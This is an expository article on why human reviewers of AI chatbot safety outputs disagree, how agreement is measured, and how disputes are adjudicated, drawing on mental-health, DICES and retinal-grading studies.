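| Effect on delivery | 16 disagreements about whether the user sees the output, eight in each direction |

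The report could also include AC1 alongside kappa, but AC1 adds little once the specific agreements are reported. If only a handful of outputs received a grade, the report should give the raw counts for that grade instead of the coefficient.

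## Why reviewers of AI outputs disagree

Reviewers A and B gave different grades to 46 of the 200 outputs. The company can't learn why from any agreement coefficient, but it needs to know because different causes have different remedies. More training won't help two reviewers who understand a rule but disagree about whether it is right, and discussing values won't help someone who clicked the wrong button.

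Suppose a user asks the company's chatbot how many sleeping tablets are safe to take. The chatbot answers that the limit is two a night and recommends seeing a doctor if sleep doesn't improve. Reviewer A grades the answer "cautious" and reviewer B grades it "suspect". Any of five causes could explain the disagreement, and more than one may apply.

| Cause | What may have happened | Test | Result that points to this cause |
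|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | B read too fast and missed the advice to see a doctor | B grades the output again weeks later without seeing the first grade | B now chooses cautious |
| Unclear rule | A counts "see a doctor" as a warning and B does not | the company defines "warning", and both grade new outputs | they disagree less about outputs of this kind |
| Missing context | A imagines a healthy adult and B imagines someone who has been drinking | the company shows both reviewers the user's earlier messages | their grades converge |
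| Different severity thresholds | both see the same small risk of an overdose, but only A accepts it | the company compares their average grades and asks them to rank outputs | B is stricter on average, but they rank outputs alike |
| Different views of what safety requires | A wants an answer that does no harm; B also wants the chatbot to ask whether the user is in distress | each gives reasons and predicts the other's grades | each predicts correctly and neither changes their mind |

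Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, group the causes of disagreement into three broader categories and match each to a remedy. Failures to understand or carry out the task call for training and quality control, ambiguous policies call for clearer wording, and conflicting values call for deliberation about whose perspectives to include. A majority vote treats all three alike. Oesterling and colleagues add that ambiguity and conflicting values are hard to separate. For example, a rule that tells a chatbot to encourage freedom and equality is vague, but making it precise requires choosing between competing ideas of freedom.

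### Regrading, clearer rules and reasons

Having reviewers grade the same outputs twice shows how much they disagree with themselves. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) measured this for an Italian and a German reviewer who rated spoken descriptions of video. When they rated overall quality again, their kappas with their own earlier ratings were 0.72 and 0.80. They were less consistent in tagging specific errors, and their tags from the two rounds overlapped by little more than half.

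The company could use the same test to estimate how many of the 46 disagreements are slips. If A regraded the 200 outputs and matched the first grade on 180, a second reviewer who had the same standards and was equally inconsistent should also match A on about 180. Slips and wavering could then account for roughly 20 of the 46. A reviewer who remembers the first grades will seem more consistent than they are, so the company should wait a few weeks before the regrading and shuffle the outputs. The test can't detect a mistake that a reviewer makes every time, like the one about warfarin.

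A company can find unclear rules by showing reviewers each other's labels and asking why they differ. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators sorted their disagreements into errors, subjective differences and "orthogonal" cases, in which both answers were correct. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted orthogonal cases as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. Orthogonal cases usually occur because the form asks for one answer when several are true, which better instructions could fix. But reviewers who have just seen a colleague's answer may concede too easily, so testing the new wording on fresh outputs gives stronger evidence.

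Asking reviewers for their reasons can reveal that they answered a different question from the one on the form. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people to rate 1,000 AI-generated images for harm and collected 5,372 optional comments. The instructions told reviewers to focus on the image, but some also judged the prompt that produced it. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Others read a distorted face as a sign of pain, or imagined a story that the picture didn't show.

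Reviewers in the same study rated separately how harmful each image was to them and how harmful others would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, men averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women averaged 0.98 and 1.21. If a form had only the question "how harmful is this?", each reviewer would have to decide whether to answer for themselves or for others. The comments are an incomplete record, since reviewers left them on only 16.8% of ratings and a third of reviewers never left one.

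People also don't always know why they chose a grade. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that explanations can be rationalisations, and propose inferring each reviewer's rules from their labels instead. Their method lists the safety-related concepts in each text, such as a mention of ammunition, and fits a simple model that predicts one reviewer's labels from those concepts. It might show that one reviewer flags every mention of drugs while another flags only instructions for making them. The models predicted the labels of AI annotators with over 80% accuracy. A model that predicts well gives the company a specific question to ask, though it doesn't prove what the reviewer's actual reason was.

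### Missing context

Reviewers often lack a fact that would settle the grade, so they make different assumptions about it. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, reports an average kappa of 0.85 between pairs of reviewers for context-dependent safety, one of its two kinds of safety. For malicious image editing, kappa was only 0.63. The paper attributes this to subtle edits whose harmful purpose is hard to infer from the finished picture. Showing reviewers the original image and the user's request would test that explanation.

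Sometimes nobody has the missing fact. If the user never said whether they had been drinking, the company can't add this to the file, and A and B really disagree about what to assume. The company can settle that with a rule, such as telling reviewers to consider any adult who might plausibly ask the question.

### Different severity thresholds

Two reviewers may see the same risk and disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The simplest way to check for this is to compare their average grades. With helpful coded as 1 and blocked as 4, A averages 1.57 and B averages 1.58, so neither is stricter overall. If B had given the stricter grade in all 46 disagreements, their averages would have differed by 0.25. Reviewers with similar averages can still differ by topic. A might be stricter about medicines and B about household chemicals, so the company should also compare averages within each topic.

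The intraclass correlation can also show whether reviewers differ in strictness. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both the consistency form, which ignores constant differences between reviewers, and the absolute agreement form, which counts them. If consistency is clearly higher, at least one reviewer is systematically stricter or more lenient than the others.

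Large projects can estimate each reviewer's strictness in a statistical model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which scored published evaluations of AI systems, did this as a check on its results. For evaluations concerning sensitive content, the standard deviation was 0.31 for strictness across reviewers and 1.50 for differences between items, so strictness affected those scores fairly little. It can matter much more when there are only one or two reviewers. The Italian reviewer of audio descriptions, for instance, never gave the maximum five stars, even to descriptions written by people.

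### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

The most detailed evidence that experts disagree about what safety requires comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), four language models each answered 90 invented messages, written as if from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Three certified psychiatrists practised with the rating scales in a 90-minute session, then independently rated all 360 responses on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written each response.

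The table shows the intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's rating, Krippendorff's alpha, and each psychiatrist's average rating.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Alpha | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
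| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight correlations fall below 0.40, the usual cut-off for poor reliability. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would raise them only to between 0.223 and 0.556. The largest gap between two psychiatrists' averages was 1.69 points, in rating whether a response was clear about the limits of an AI system and advised professional help when needed.

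Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the three ratings of a response lay from their mean. They report the greatest disagreement on suicide and self-harm, with average deviations of 0.598 and 0.566 points, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. In their table, however, responses about hallucinations averaged slightly higher, at 0.602, so reviewers seem to have disagreed about as much on psychosis as on suicide. Still, seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm. The difference between suicide and ADHD was 0.137 points (95% interval 0.024 to 0.256), which is probably real but small on a five-point scale.

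In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. Psychiatrist A put safety first, asking whether a response could hurt someone, and usually passed one that avoided active harm. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make someone close the chat and not return. C emphasised cultural context and gave a high grade for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies, not measurement error, and that better calibration could not resolve it.

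### What a negative alpha means

An alpha of −0.203 means that the psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries 20% more than they would have if all 1,080 ratings had been randomly shuffled, with larger gaps between ratings counting as more disagreement. Alpha can be negative even when reviewers agree completely about which outputs are better, so a negative value doesn't show that one psychiatrist liked exactly the responses that another disliked.

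In a hypothetical set of 100 outputs, one reviewer gives 50 of them a 4 and the other 50 a 5. A stricter reviewer gives the first group a 2 and the second group a 3. They rank the outputs identically, yet ordinal alpha is −0.59. Alpha is negative because the two ratings of each output are always two points apart, while ratings paired at random from the whole set would often match. For the same ratings, the intraclass correlation is 0.11 for absolute agreement, which counts the difference in strictness, and 1 for consistency, which ignores it.

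Much the same seems to have happened with boundaries. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), while A's ratings were spread over 3, 4 and 5. A's rating made little difference to C's. Jafari and colleagues point out that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but that is close to C's overall rate. The psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries rose and fell together slightly, although their averages were far apart. The intraclass correlation was 0.087, and it could not have been positive if the ratings had moved in opposite directions overall. The paper's statement that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low is a fair description of the averages, but not of how the ratings changed from one response to the next.

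### How far the psychiatrists' results support the conclusion

Low variation between the outputs explains some of the poor reliability. The intraclass correlation falls when outputs are similar, even if reviewers are just as accurate. With an error variance of 0.5, the correlation is 0.67 when the variance between outputs is 1, but 0.17 when it is 0.1. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* notes that the same is true of brain scans, and that researchers can raise the coefficient by choosing participants who differ more.

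This matters most for the two harm factors. A score of 5 means no foreseeable harm, and the psychiatrists' average ratings ranged from 3.94 to 4.78, so most responses were probably close to harmless. Their ratings differed from the mean by an average of 0.48 points for severity and 0.47 for likelihood, slightly less than the 0.52 across all factors. Yet these two factors have the second and third lowest correlations. The study therefore provides only weak evidence about whether psychiatrists can agree on which responses are dangerous, and a better test would need more dangerous responses.

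An unclear rule might explain the result for boundaries. Low variation can't, because the average deviation was 0.77 points, the largest of any factor. The rubric gives a 2 for "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 for a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A response that recommends a psychiatrist, makes no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. A said it was enough for a response to refer the user to professional help without claiming to be therapy. C required an explicit statement of the AI's role, which is arguably closer to the printed rubric.

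Asking two separate questions would probably remove much of this disagreement, since A and C could hardly differ about whether a response contains the words "I am an AI". The rubric in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) already separates guiding users to human care from recognising the limits of AI. A and C might still disagree about whether a chatbot must always give the disclaimer, which would be a real difference of values. But the company could settle that with one policy decision, and the disagreement would no longer affect hundreds of ratings.

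In the study's rubric, a high harm score means that a response is harmless, but in the results section Jafari and colleagues treat high scores as more harm and conclude that psychiatrist C saw the most danger. If C followed the rubric, C was the most lenient of the three psychiatrists about harm and the strictest about boundaries and empathy. This fits the idea that the psychiatrists had different priorities, but not the unified outlook that Jafari and colleagues attribute to C.

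The study also used only three psychiatrists. Each outlook belongs to one person, so the study can't separate a clinical philosophy from that person's habits, and another three psychiatrists might have agreed much more or much less. The narrow margins of error leave out this uncertainty if, as seems likely, they come from resampling the responses and not the psychiatrists. The interviews took place after the ratings, so some of the explanations may be rationalisations. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't show how often they would have rated the same response differently a second time.

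Jafari and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their result an existence proof that needs replication. It shows that careful experts with shared instructions can differ systematically. Rater A rated higher than rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%, and random slips would not produce such a lopsided split. I don't think the result shows that better rules would fail, because the factor with the worst agreement also had a rule that two sensible people could read differently.

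### Crowd reviewers, trust and safety experts and DICES

Larger groups of reviewers make it easier to separate individual habits from shared views. An early dataset built for this purpose is DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), which Google researchers and colleagues published in 2023. One part of it, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. All 123 reviewers judged the final reply in every conversation against 16 safety criteria. They were recruited in the United States, in roughly equal numbers from twelve combinations of age group and ethnicity.

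In *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) compared these judgements with labels from Google's trust and safety experts. They first excluded 19 of the 123 people, leaving 104. The dataset's creators had flagged those 19 as unreliable for reasons such as rating too fast or giving every conversation the same answers.

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Crowd majority: safe** | 46% | 30% |
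| **Crowd majority: unsafe** | 4% | 20% |

The crowd majority and the experts disagreed on 34% of conversations, and an alpha-like coefficient for agreement between the two groups was 0.20. In most of the disagreements, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the crowd majority did not, which suggests that the two groups had different thresholds for calling a conversation unsafe. The experts called half the conversations unsafe and the crowd majority called 24% unsafe, so they had to disagree on at least 26%.

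Agreement also depended on the reason for a label, so thresholds don't explain all of the disagreement. The coefficient was 0.40 for political content but 0.13 for violations of the company's own policies, which crowd reviewers had less chance to learn well. In one conversation, a user talked excitedly about fireworks and the chatbot joined in. The experts marked it unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods. A reviewer who didn't know this might see only a pleasant chat about a holiday, so the disagreement seems to come from missing context or an unfamiliar rule. The coefficient was lowest, at 0.08, for conversations about gender and sexism. Crowd reviewers were fairly consistent with one another on these, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

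Demographic groups differed little in their overall agreement with the experts, with coefficients from 0.16 for White reviewers to 0.23 for Millennials, but they could differ much more on a single conversation. When a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied enthusiastically, 71% of Black reviewers, 70% of Latine reviewers and 59% of Asian reviewers called the reply unsafe, compared with 44% of White reviewers. The experts also called it unsafe, but a majority vote among White reviewers alone would not have flagged it.

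### How consistently groups use a severity scale

The DICES comparison uses labels of safe and unsafe, so it can't show whether groups mean the same thing by the middle scores of a graded scale. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI*, studied this with ratings of prompts and AI-generated images on a scale from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). They grouped reviewers by combinations of ethnicity, age and gender (for example, young Black men) and took each group's most common score for an image. Five experts also labelled every image safe or unsafe.

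Their first measure tests whether a higher score from a group reliably means more harm by the experts' standard. For each score $s$, let $p(s)$ be the share of expert labels that are "unsafe" among images to which the group gave exactly that score. Mishra and colleagues calculate

$$Y(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\Big(p(s) - \max_{j \le i}\, p(j)\Big),$$

then add up the results for all scores and divide by the largest possible total, which is 6 on this scale. They call this the monotonic precision area. A group with unsafe shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at scores 0 to 4 gets 0.67. A group with 10%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 90% gets 0.53, because its scores of 1, 2 and 3 all mean the same thing.

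The second measure, the weighted recall area, is the chance that a randomly chosen image with an "unsafe" expert label has a higher score than one with a "safe" label. In simulations, lowering many scores hardly changed the first measure but reduced the second. Using high scores at random for harmful images did the reverse. The two measures together can therefore help distinguish a strict or lenient group from one that uses the scale inconsistently.

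Latinx and East Asian reviewers distinguished safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups, but their higher scores were the least reliable sign of greater harm. A simple difference in strictness would have produced the opposite pattern. For East Asian reviewers, images scored 3 were not consistently more likely to be unsafe than images scored 1. Across all reviewers, scores tracked the experts' labels less closely for bias than for sexual or violent images.

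A group could look unresponsive in these results because it has a consistent but different idea of harm, rather than because it is worse at judging severity. Mishra and colleagues assume that every image has one true severity and use the experts' labels to stand in for it. They propose using other crowd reviewers as the reference instead, which would show whether a group differs only from the experts or also from most other reviewers.

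### Error to be reduced or information to be kept

One long-standing approach is to treat disagreement mainly as error. Researchers write stricter instructions, remove unreliable reviewers and combine the remaining labels by voting or averaging. This suits a company that has to apply one policy, because a user's treatment should not depend on which reviewer is on duty.

Wang and colleagues, in the DICES comparison, argue instead that differences between crowd and experts reflect different kinds of expertise, and that designers of labelling tasks should not try to eliminate subjectivity. Jafari and colleagues similarly want reviewers to state their outlook before they start, so that each rating stays linked to it. They object that an average may represent nobody's judgement. On their boundaries scale, A's 4 and C's 2 average to 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in a response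 that is still somewhat too directive, a description that neither psychiatrist gave.

Slips support the case for reducing disagreement. A wrong click contains no useful information about safety, but a dataset that preserves every label may present it as a minority view. Even DICES, whose purpose is to study disagreement, flagged 19 reviewers as unreliable. This can wrongly flag a reviewer who sincerely finds every conversation safe, since that reviewer looks the same as one who marks everything safe without reading. Disagreement caused by missing context is also mostly worth reducing, provided the company can supply the missing fact.

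Unclear rules are also a reason to get reviewers to agree, but the company should keep the original grades long enough to see which rule caused the disagreement. When reviewers disagree because they use different thresholds, the right response depends on what the company needs. If it needs one delivery policy, it should choose a threshold and train reviewers to use it, but doing so would destroy the evidence if it wants to know how much risk its users will tolerate.

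The case for keeping a disagreement on record is strongest when reviewers have different views of what safety requires. If A and B still differ about the sleeping tablets after regrading the answer, reading a clearer rule and seeing the whole conversation, another training session may only teach one of them to record a grade they disagree with. The company can act on one grade, but it should keep both and the reasons for them.

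## How disagreements are adjudicated

A company that keeps both grades on file still has to decide whether to deliver the output, so it needs a way to settle on one grade. It can calculate that grade from the ones reviewers have already given, or have someone look at the output again.

### Three reviewers and three different grades

Suppose a user asks how to keep a room warm during a power cut, and the chatbot recommends running a camping stove with a window slightly open. Reviewer A sees practical advice and records "helpful". Reviewer B reads the mention of the open window as a warning and records "cautious". Reviewer C knows that a stove can fill a room with carbon monoxide even with a window open, and records "blocked".

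| Procedure | What goes in | Who decides | What to record | Result for the stove answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | independent grades | nobody; the company counts | the number of votes for each grade | none |
| Median grade | independent grades on an ordered scale | nobody; the company takes the middle grade | every grade | cautious |
| Most severe grade wins | independent grades on an ordered scale | in effect, the strictest reviewer | every grade, and who gave the deciding one | blocked |
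| Senior reviewer | the output and the conflicting grades | one experienced person | the decision and the reason | blocked, if the senior reviewer knows about carbon monoxide |
| Discussion to consensus | the output, the grades and the reviewers' reasons | the original reviewers together | the original grades, the final grade and what changed | probably blocked, once C explains |
| Panel vote | the output and the proposed grades | people who did not grade it before | the proposals and the votes | depends on what the panel knows |

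C is right about the stove, but under the median grade, the answer would go to the user because two of the three reviewers would have delivered it. With an odd number of reviewers, the median always falls on the side of the delivery line that most of them chose. It works like a majority vote at every boundary on the scale, so it gives an answer even when no grade has a majority. *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, a comparison of portable eye cameras, used the median this way. Two ophthalmologists graded each image, a third joined when they disagreed about whether disease was present, and the median became the consensus grade.

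The median requires an ordered scale. Among JudiBench's four actions, "review" doesn't clearly lie between "warn" and "refuse", so the median of "allow", "review" and "refuse" has no obvious meaning.

A majority vote can be more accurate than a single reviewer if reviewers make unrelated mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each answer a yes-or-no safety question correctly 80% of the time. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of outputs, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. If there are four grades and mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the majority is still right on 89.6% of outputs and wrong on 3.8%. On the other 6.6%, all three reviewers choose different grades, so the company needs another procedure.

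Leaving those cases out can make majority voting look more consistent than it is. In *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018) had experienced readers grade photographs of 129 eyes on a 12-step scale of damage from diabetes. They ran each of three procedures twice to test reproducibility. Weighted kappa was above 0.8 for a single reader, for two readers with a senior adjudicator, and for a majority of three or more readers. Majority voting had the highest kappa, but it classed 11% of the eyes as ungradable, compared with 1.5% for the other two procedures. Some of its advantage may come from dropping harder images. Domalpally and colleagues recommend two readers and an adjudicator because that procedure was reproducible and lost little data.

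### Letting the most severe grade win

Taking the most severe grade makes sense when each grade describes a different part of the item under review. In *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, English screening staff photographed more than one area of each eye and gave the eye the worst grade found in any of them, since a healthy area doesn't cancel out disease elsewhere. But when three reviewers read the same chatbot answer, one reviewer's severe grade may reflect a problem the others missed or may be a mistake, and under this rule it becomes the final grade in both cases.

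The downside depends on how often reviewers flag harmless outputs. Suppose three independent reviewers each catch 70% of harmful outputs and pass 98% of harmless ones, and they review 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are harmful.

| Procedure | Harmful outputs caught | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 35 | 15 | 19 |
| Majority of three | 39 | 11 | 1 |
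| Most severe of three | 49 | 1 | 56 |

Taking the majority grade almost eliminates false alarms but still misses more than a fifth of the harmful outputs. Taking the most severe grade catches nearly all of them, but more than half of the outputs it holds back are harmless. Adding reviewers makes this worse. With ten reviewers, 18% of the harmless outputs would draw an objection from at least one.

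The company could reasonably accept that for answers about poisons, where one missed output might kill somebody, and reject it for answers about stain removal. It could also use the most severe grade to hold the output temporarily while a person reviews the case, who can then release it.

### A senior reviewer or a discussion

Bringing in a third reviewer only when two disagree saves work. On a yes-or-no question, the third reviewer's choice always creates a majority, so the result is the same as if all three had graded everything. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, the first two disagree on 32% of outputs. The third reviewer grades only those, and the final answers are still 89.6% correct.

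Seniority helps only if the senior reviewer is better at the disputed cases. If the senior reviewer is right on 90% of those cases, overall accuracy rises to 92.8%. But a reviewer who is right on 90% of all outputs may do much worse on the disputed ones.

Some projects let a senior reviewer do more than break ties. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, a study in Egypt, three ophthalmologists graded each photograph. If they weren't unanimous, one of two consultants with at least 14 years of experience decided, so a consultant could overrule two graders who agreed. This makes sense if experienced reviewers notice signs that others miss, but if the dispute is about how much risk to accept, the reference label reflects only one person's tolerance for risk.

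*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested AI systems on the records of patients with a blood cancer. A senior haematologist settled each disagreement between the two original annotators, using the same records and cutoff dates they had used. The haematologist also classified the disagreements. The categories included slips that wouldn't alter a clinical decision, conclusions that led to different treatment, and answers that were both correct but differed in detail. A company that classified its disputes in a similar way could count how many would have affected a user.

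In a discussion, the original reviewers explain their grades and try to agree. C could tell A and B about carbon monoxide, and both would probably change their minds for a good reason. But A and B might also persuade C that a warning is enough, or C might give way because the next case is waiting. The final record would show three matching grades in all three cases. The company should save the independent grades before the discussion starts and note which fact or rule changed a reviewer's mind.

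Discussion is also expensive. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), at least two people extracted details of how research papers used human annotators. They discussed their differences, and a third person decided when they couldn't agree. The annotation and adjudication cost about €6,300 in staff time for 72 annotation tasks, or almost €90 each.

### How JudiBench settles a case

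JudiBench, by He and colleagues, combines most of these elements. Two reviewers from a pool of five label each case without seeing each other's labels or getting help from a language model. A model then labels the case separately. The case goes to adjudication unless both reviewers and the model agree.

A sixth person, the lead adjudicator, proposes a resolution, and so does a second language model. The three reviewers from the pool who haven't labelled the case then compare the two proposals and vote, without knowing which one came from the model.

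Adjudication covered 4,964 cases, or 18% of the total. In 932 of these, the two reviewers had agreed, and the case was adjudicated only because the model had given a different label.

Hiding who wrote each proposal is sensible, because voters might otherwise defer to the lead adjudicator or, if they distrust language models, reject the model's proposal without reading it closely. The lead adjudicator also can't settle the matter alone. But the voters start from two proposed answers instead of grading the case from scratch, so their votes aren't independent ratings. If both proposals are wrong, the voters may have no correct option to choose.

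The procedure also takes a lot of work. If the lead adjudicator and all three voters considered every disputed case, adjudication added nearly 20,000 human judgements to the 55,638 original labels. A small company could keep the parts that take the least work, such as hiding names and using voters who have no earlier grade to defend.

### Errors that everyone shares

Most adjudication procedures don't re-examine outputs on which the reviewers agreed. The myeloma study, for example, used the annotators' shared answer without adjudication. This saves a lot of time and is fairly safe if mistakes are independent. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, all three will be wrong on only 0.8% of outputs.

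The result is very different when reviewers share mistakes. Suppose each reviewer is still right 80% of the time, but all three make the same mistake on some outputs, as they did on the warfarin answer. Their mistakes on the remaining outputs are independent. The last column shows how many labels would be wrong even if a perfect adjudicator settled every disagreement.

| Outputs that mislead all three | Agreement between two reviewers | Majority correct | Wrong after perfect adjudication |
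|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 89.6% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 82% | 86.9% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 100% | 80.0% | 20.0% |

Reviewer agreement rises from the top of the table to the bottom, while the majority label becomes less accurate. In the last row, the reviewers never disagree, so no items go to the perfect adjudicator and a fifth of the labels remain wrong.

Leaving shared errors uncorrected can also make an automated system look more accurate than it is. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with 13 people who graded photographs for a national screening programme. If the algorithm and the human grader agreed on an image that hadn't gone to adjudication, their shared grade became the reference. If both had missed the same disease, the comparison would have counted both as correct.

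One way to catch errors in labels that reviewers agree on is to add a model, as JudiBench does. Its model reopened 932 of the 23,787 cases on which the reviewers agreed, or about 4%. Some or all of those 932 labels may have been correct, since the model may have made the mistake. The model can also miss an error that it shares with the reviewers, which could happen if an ambiguous rule misleads people and models in the same way.

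Another remedy is to have a specialist who hadn't attended A and B's training session regrade a random sample of 30 of the 154 outputs on which they agreed. Finding no wrong grades would be reassuring but not conclusive, because if 13 of the 154 shared grades were wrong, the sample would miss all 13 about one time in twenty. The company could improve its chances of catching dangerous mistakes by sampling more heavily from topics where they could occur, such as medicines.

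### What adjudication changed in retinal grading

The most detailed evidence on adjudication here comes from grading photographs of the retina. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, and doctors grade the damage as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage). Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade photographs independently. The specialists then discussed every image they had disagreed on, partly in writing and partly in live sessions, until they reached consensus.

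The table compares their majority grade before discussion with the consensus afterwards, for 1,813 images.

| Majority grade | Kept | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,469 | 80 | 0 |
| mild | 62 | 3 | 4 |
| moderate | 118 | 13 | 10 |
| severe | 36 | 1 | 1 |
| proliferative | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | 1,700 | 97 | 16 |

Discussion changed 113 grades (6%) and raised 97 of them. In 80 cases, the majority had seen no disease. The specialists discussed only images on which they disagreed, so in these cases one specialist had presumably seen disease and persuaded the other two. A majority vote would have discarded that specialist's observation.

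These changes mattered most for patients who needed attention. By consensus, 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. The majority grade had identified 185 of them (88.1%), and individual specialists had identified between 74% and 82%. The 25 images that the majority missed would be hard to guess from the quadratic kappa between the majority and consensus grades, which was 0.91.

Krause and colleagues also compared the specialists' consensus with the majority grades of three general ophthalmologists. A specialist examined all 193 differences and gave a likely cause for each. The ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, in 69 cases. Another 39 differences were about whether a mark was disease or an artefact, such as dust on the lens, and 30 were about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage.

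These results are somewhat circular because the consensus came from the same three specialists whose earlier grades it corrected. If one of them had been persuasive and wrong, the study would have counted the other two as mistaken. The accuracy of a retinal-grading algorithm offers a partial check. Microaneurysms can be smaller than a pixel in a low-resolution image, so higher resolution should help an algorithm find them. When Krause and colleagues raised the resolution, the algorithm became much better at matching the consensus on mild or worse disease, but improved by less than 1% against the majority grades. Against the consensus, its area under the curve, which measures how well it ranks diseased images above healthy ones, rose from 0.952 to 0.984.

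This suggests that the consensus reflected real signs that the majority had missed. The support is only modest, though, because the pattern didn't hold for moderate or worse disease, where higher resolution alone raised the area from 0.942 to 0.960 against the consensus and from 0.952 to 0.978 against the majority.

### Would another panel reach the same result?

A consensus is more useful if a different panel would have reached it too. *Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Schaekermann, Hammel et al., 2019) tested this with five panels of three retina specialists. Each panel adjudicated 499 images. A baseline panel met in person. The other four used an online tool that passed each disputed image from one specialist to the next until they agreed. Two of these four panels discussed only the overall severity, and the other two used a rubric based on specific features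 in the image.

The four online panels agreed with the baseline panel, with quadratic-weighted kappas of 0.948 and 0.943 without the rubric, and 0.921 and 0.963 with it. Panels with the rubric needed fewer rounds to agree. This makes sense, because two specialists who disagree over a grade of "moderate" can look again once they know that one of them counted a haemorrhage the other missed.

Important disagreements can remain even when quadratic kappa is above 0.9. Krause's majority and consensus grades reached 0.91 with 25 missed cases between them, although the mix of images was different and the two figures aren't strictly comparable. However, five groups of specialists reached similar grades after separate discussions, which would be hard to explain if the most forceful person in each group had imposed an opinion.

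### How far the retinal evidence applies to safety rules

A retina specialist who sees a microaneurysm can point to it. In the stove case, C can do nearly the same by citing a fact about carbon monoxide that A and B can check, so the retinal results probably apply well to disputes like this. They suggest that the company should be wary of majority votes when harm is easy to overlook, and should let a lone dissenter show what the others missed.

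Other safety disputes have nothing comparable to settle them. If the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had reached a consensus on disclaimers, they would have agreed on a policy, and a panel with different members could reasonably have agreed on a different one.

Retinal grading also raises questions that the images can't settle. Some of Krause's specialists treated fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of vision as grounds for referral, but the standard protocol for those images set the limit at one. (A disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye.) The specialists followed the protocol for those images, while the project used the limit of two for another set. The specialists also found the official definitions unclear in places, such as the boundary between moderate and severe disease. They resolved many of their disagreements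 only after agreeing on more precise definitions, and said afterwards that they had been more exact than they usually are in everyday practice.

The retinal study includes disputes about what is in the image and disputes about where to draw the line between grades. Safety grading seems to have more of the second kind, which is the main reason to doubt that separate safety panels would agree with each other as closely as the retinal panels did. The company could test this by giving A and B's 46 disputed outputs to two panels that have no contact with each other. If the panels agreed on chemistry and medicines but not on tone or disclaimers, the company would know that tone and disclaimers needed a policy decision rather than another expert.

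In the Hindustan Times, Tallam argues that such decisions belong to the institution. If reviewers disagree about whether a customer-service bot should offer an immediate refund or try to fix the product first, a majority of contract workers shouldn't set the company's refund policy. The same argument applies to how much risk a health chatbot may take with its users. Managers may choose badly, but unlike contractors paid by the item, they can change the policy and be held accountable for it.

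### Order, seniority and suggestions from a model

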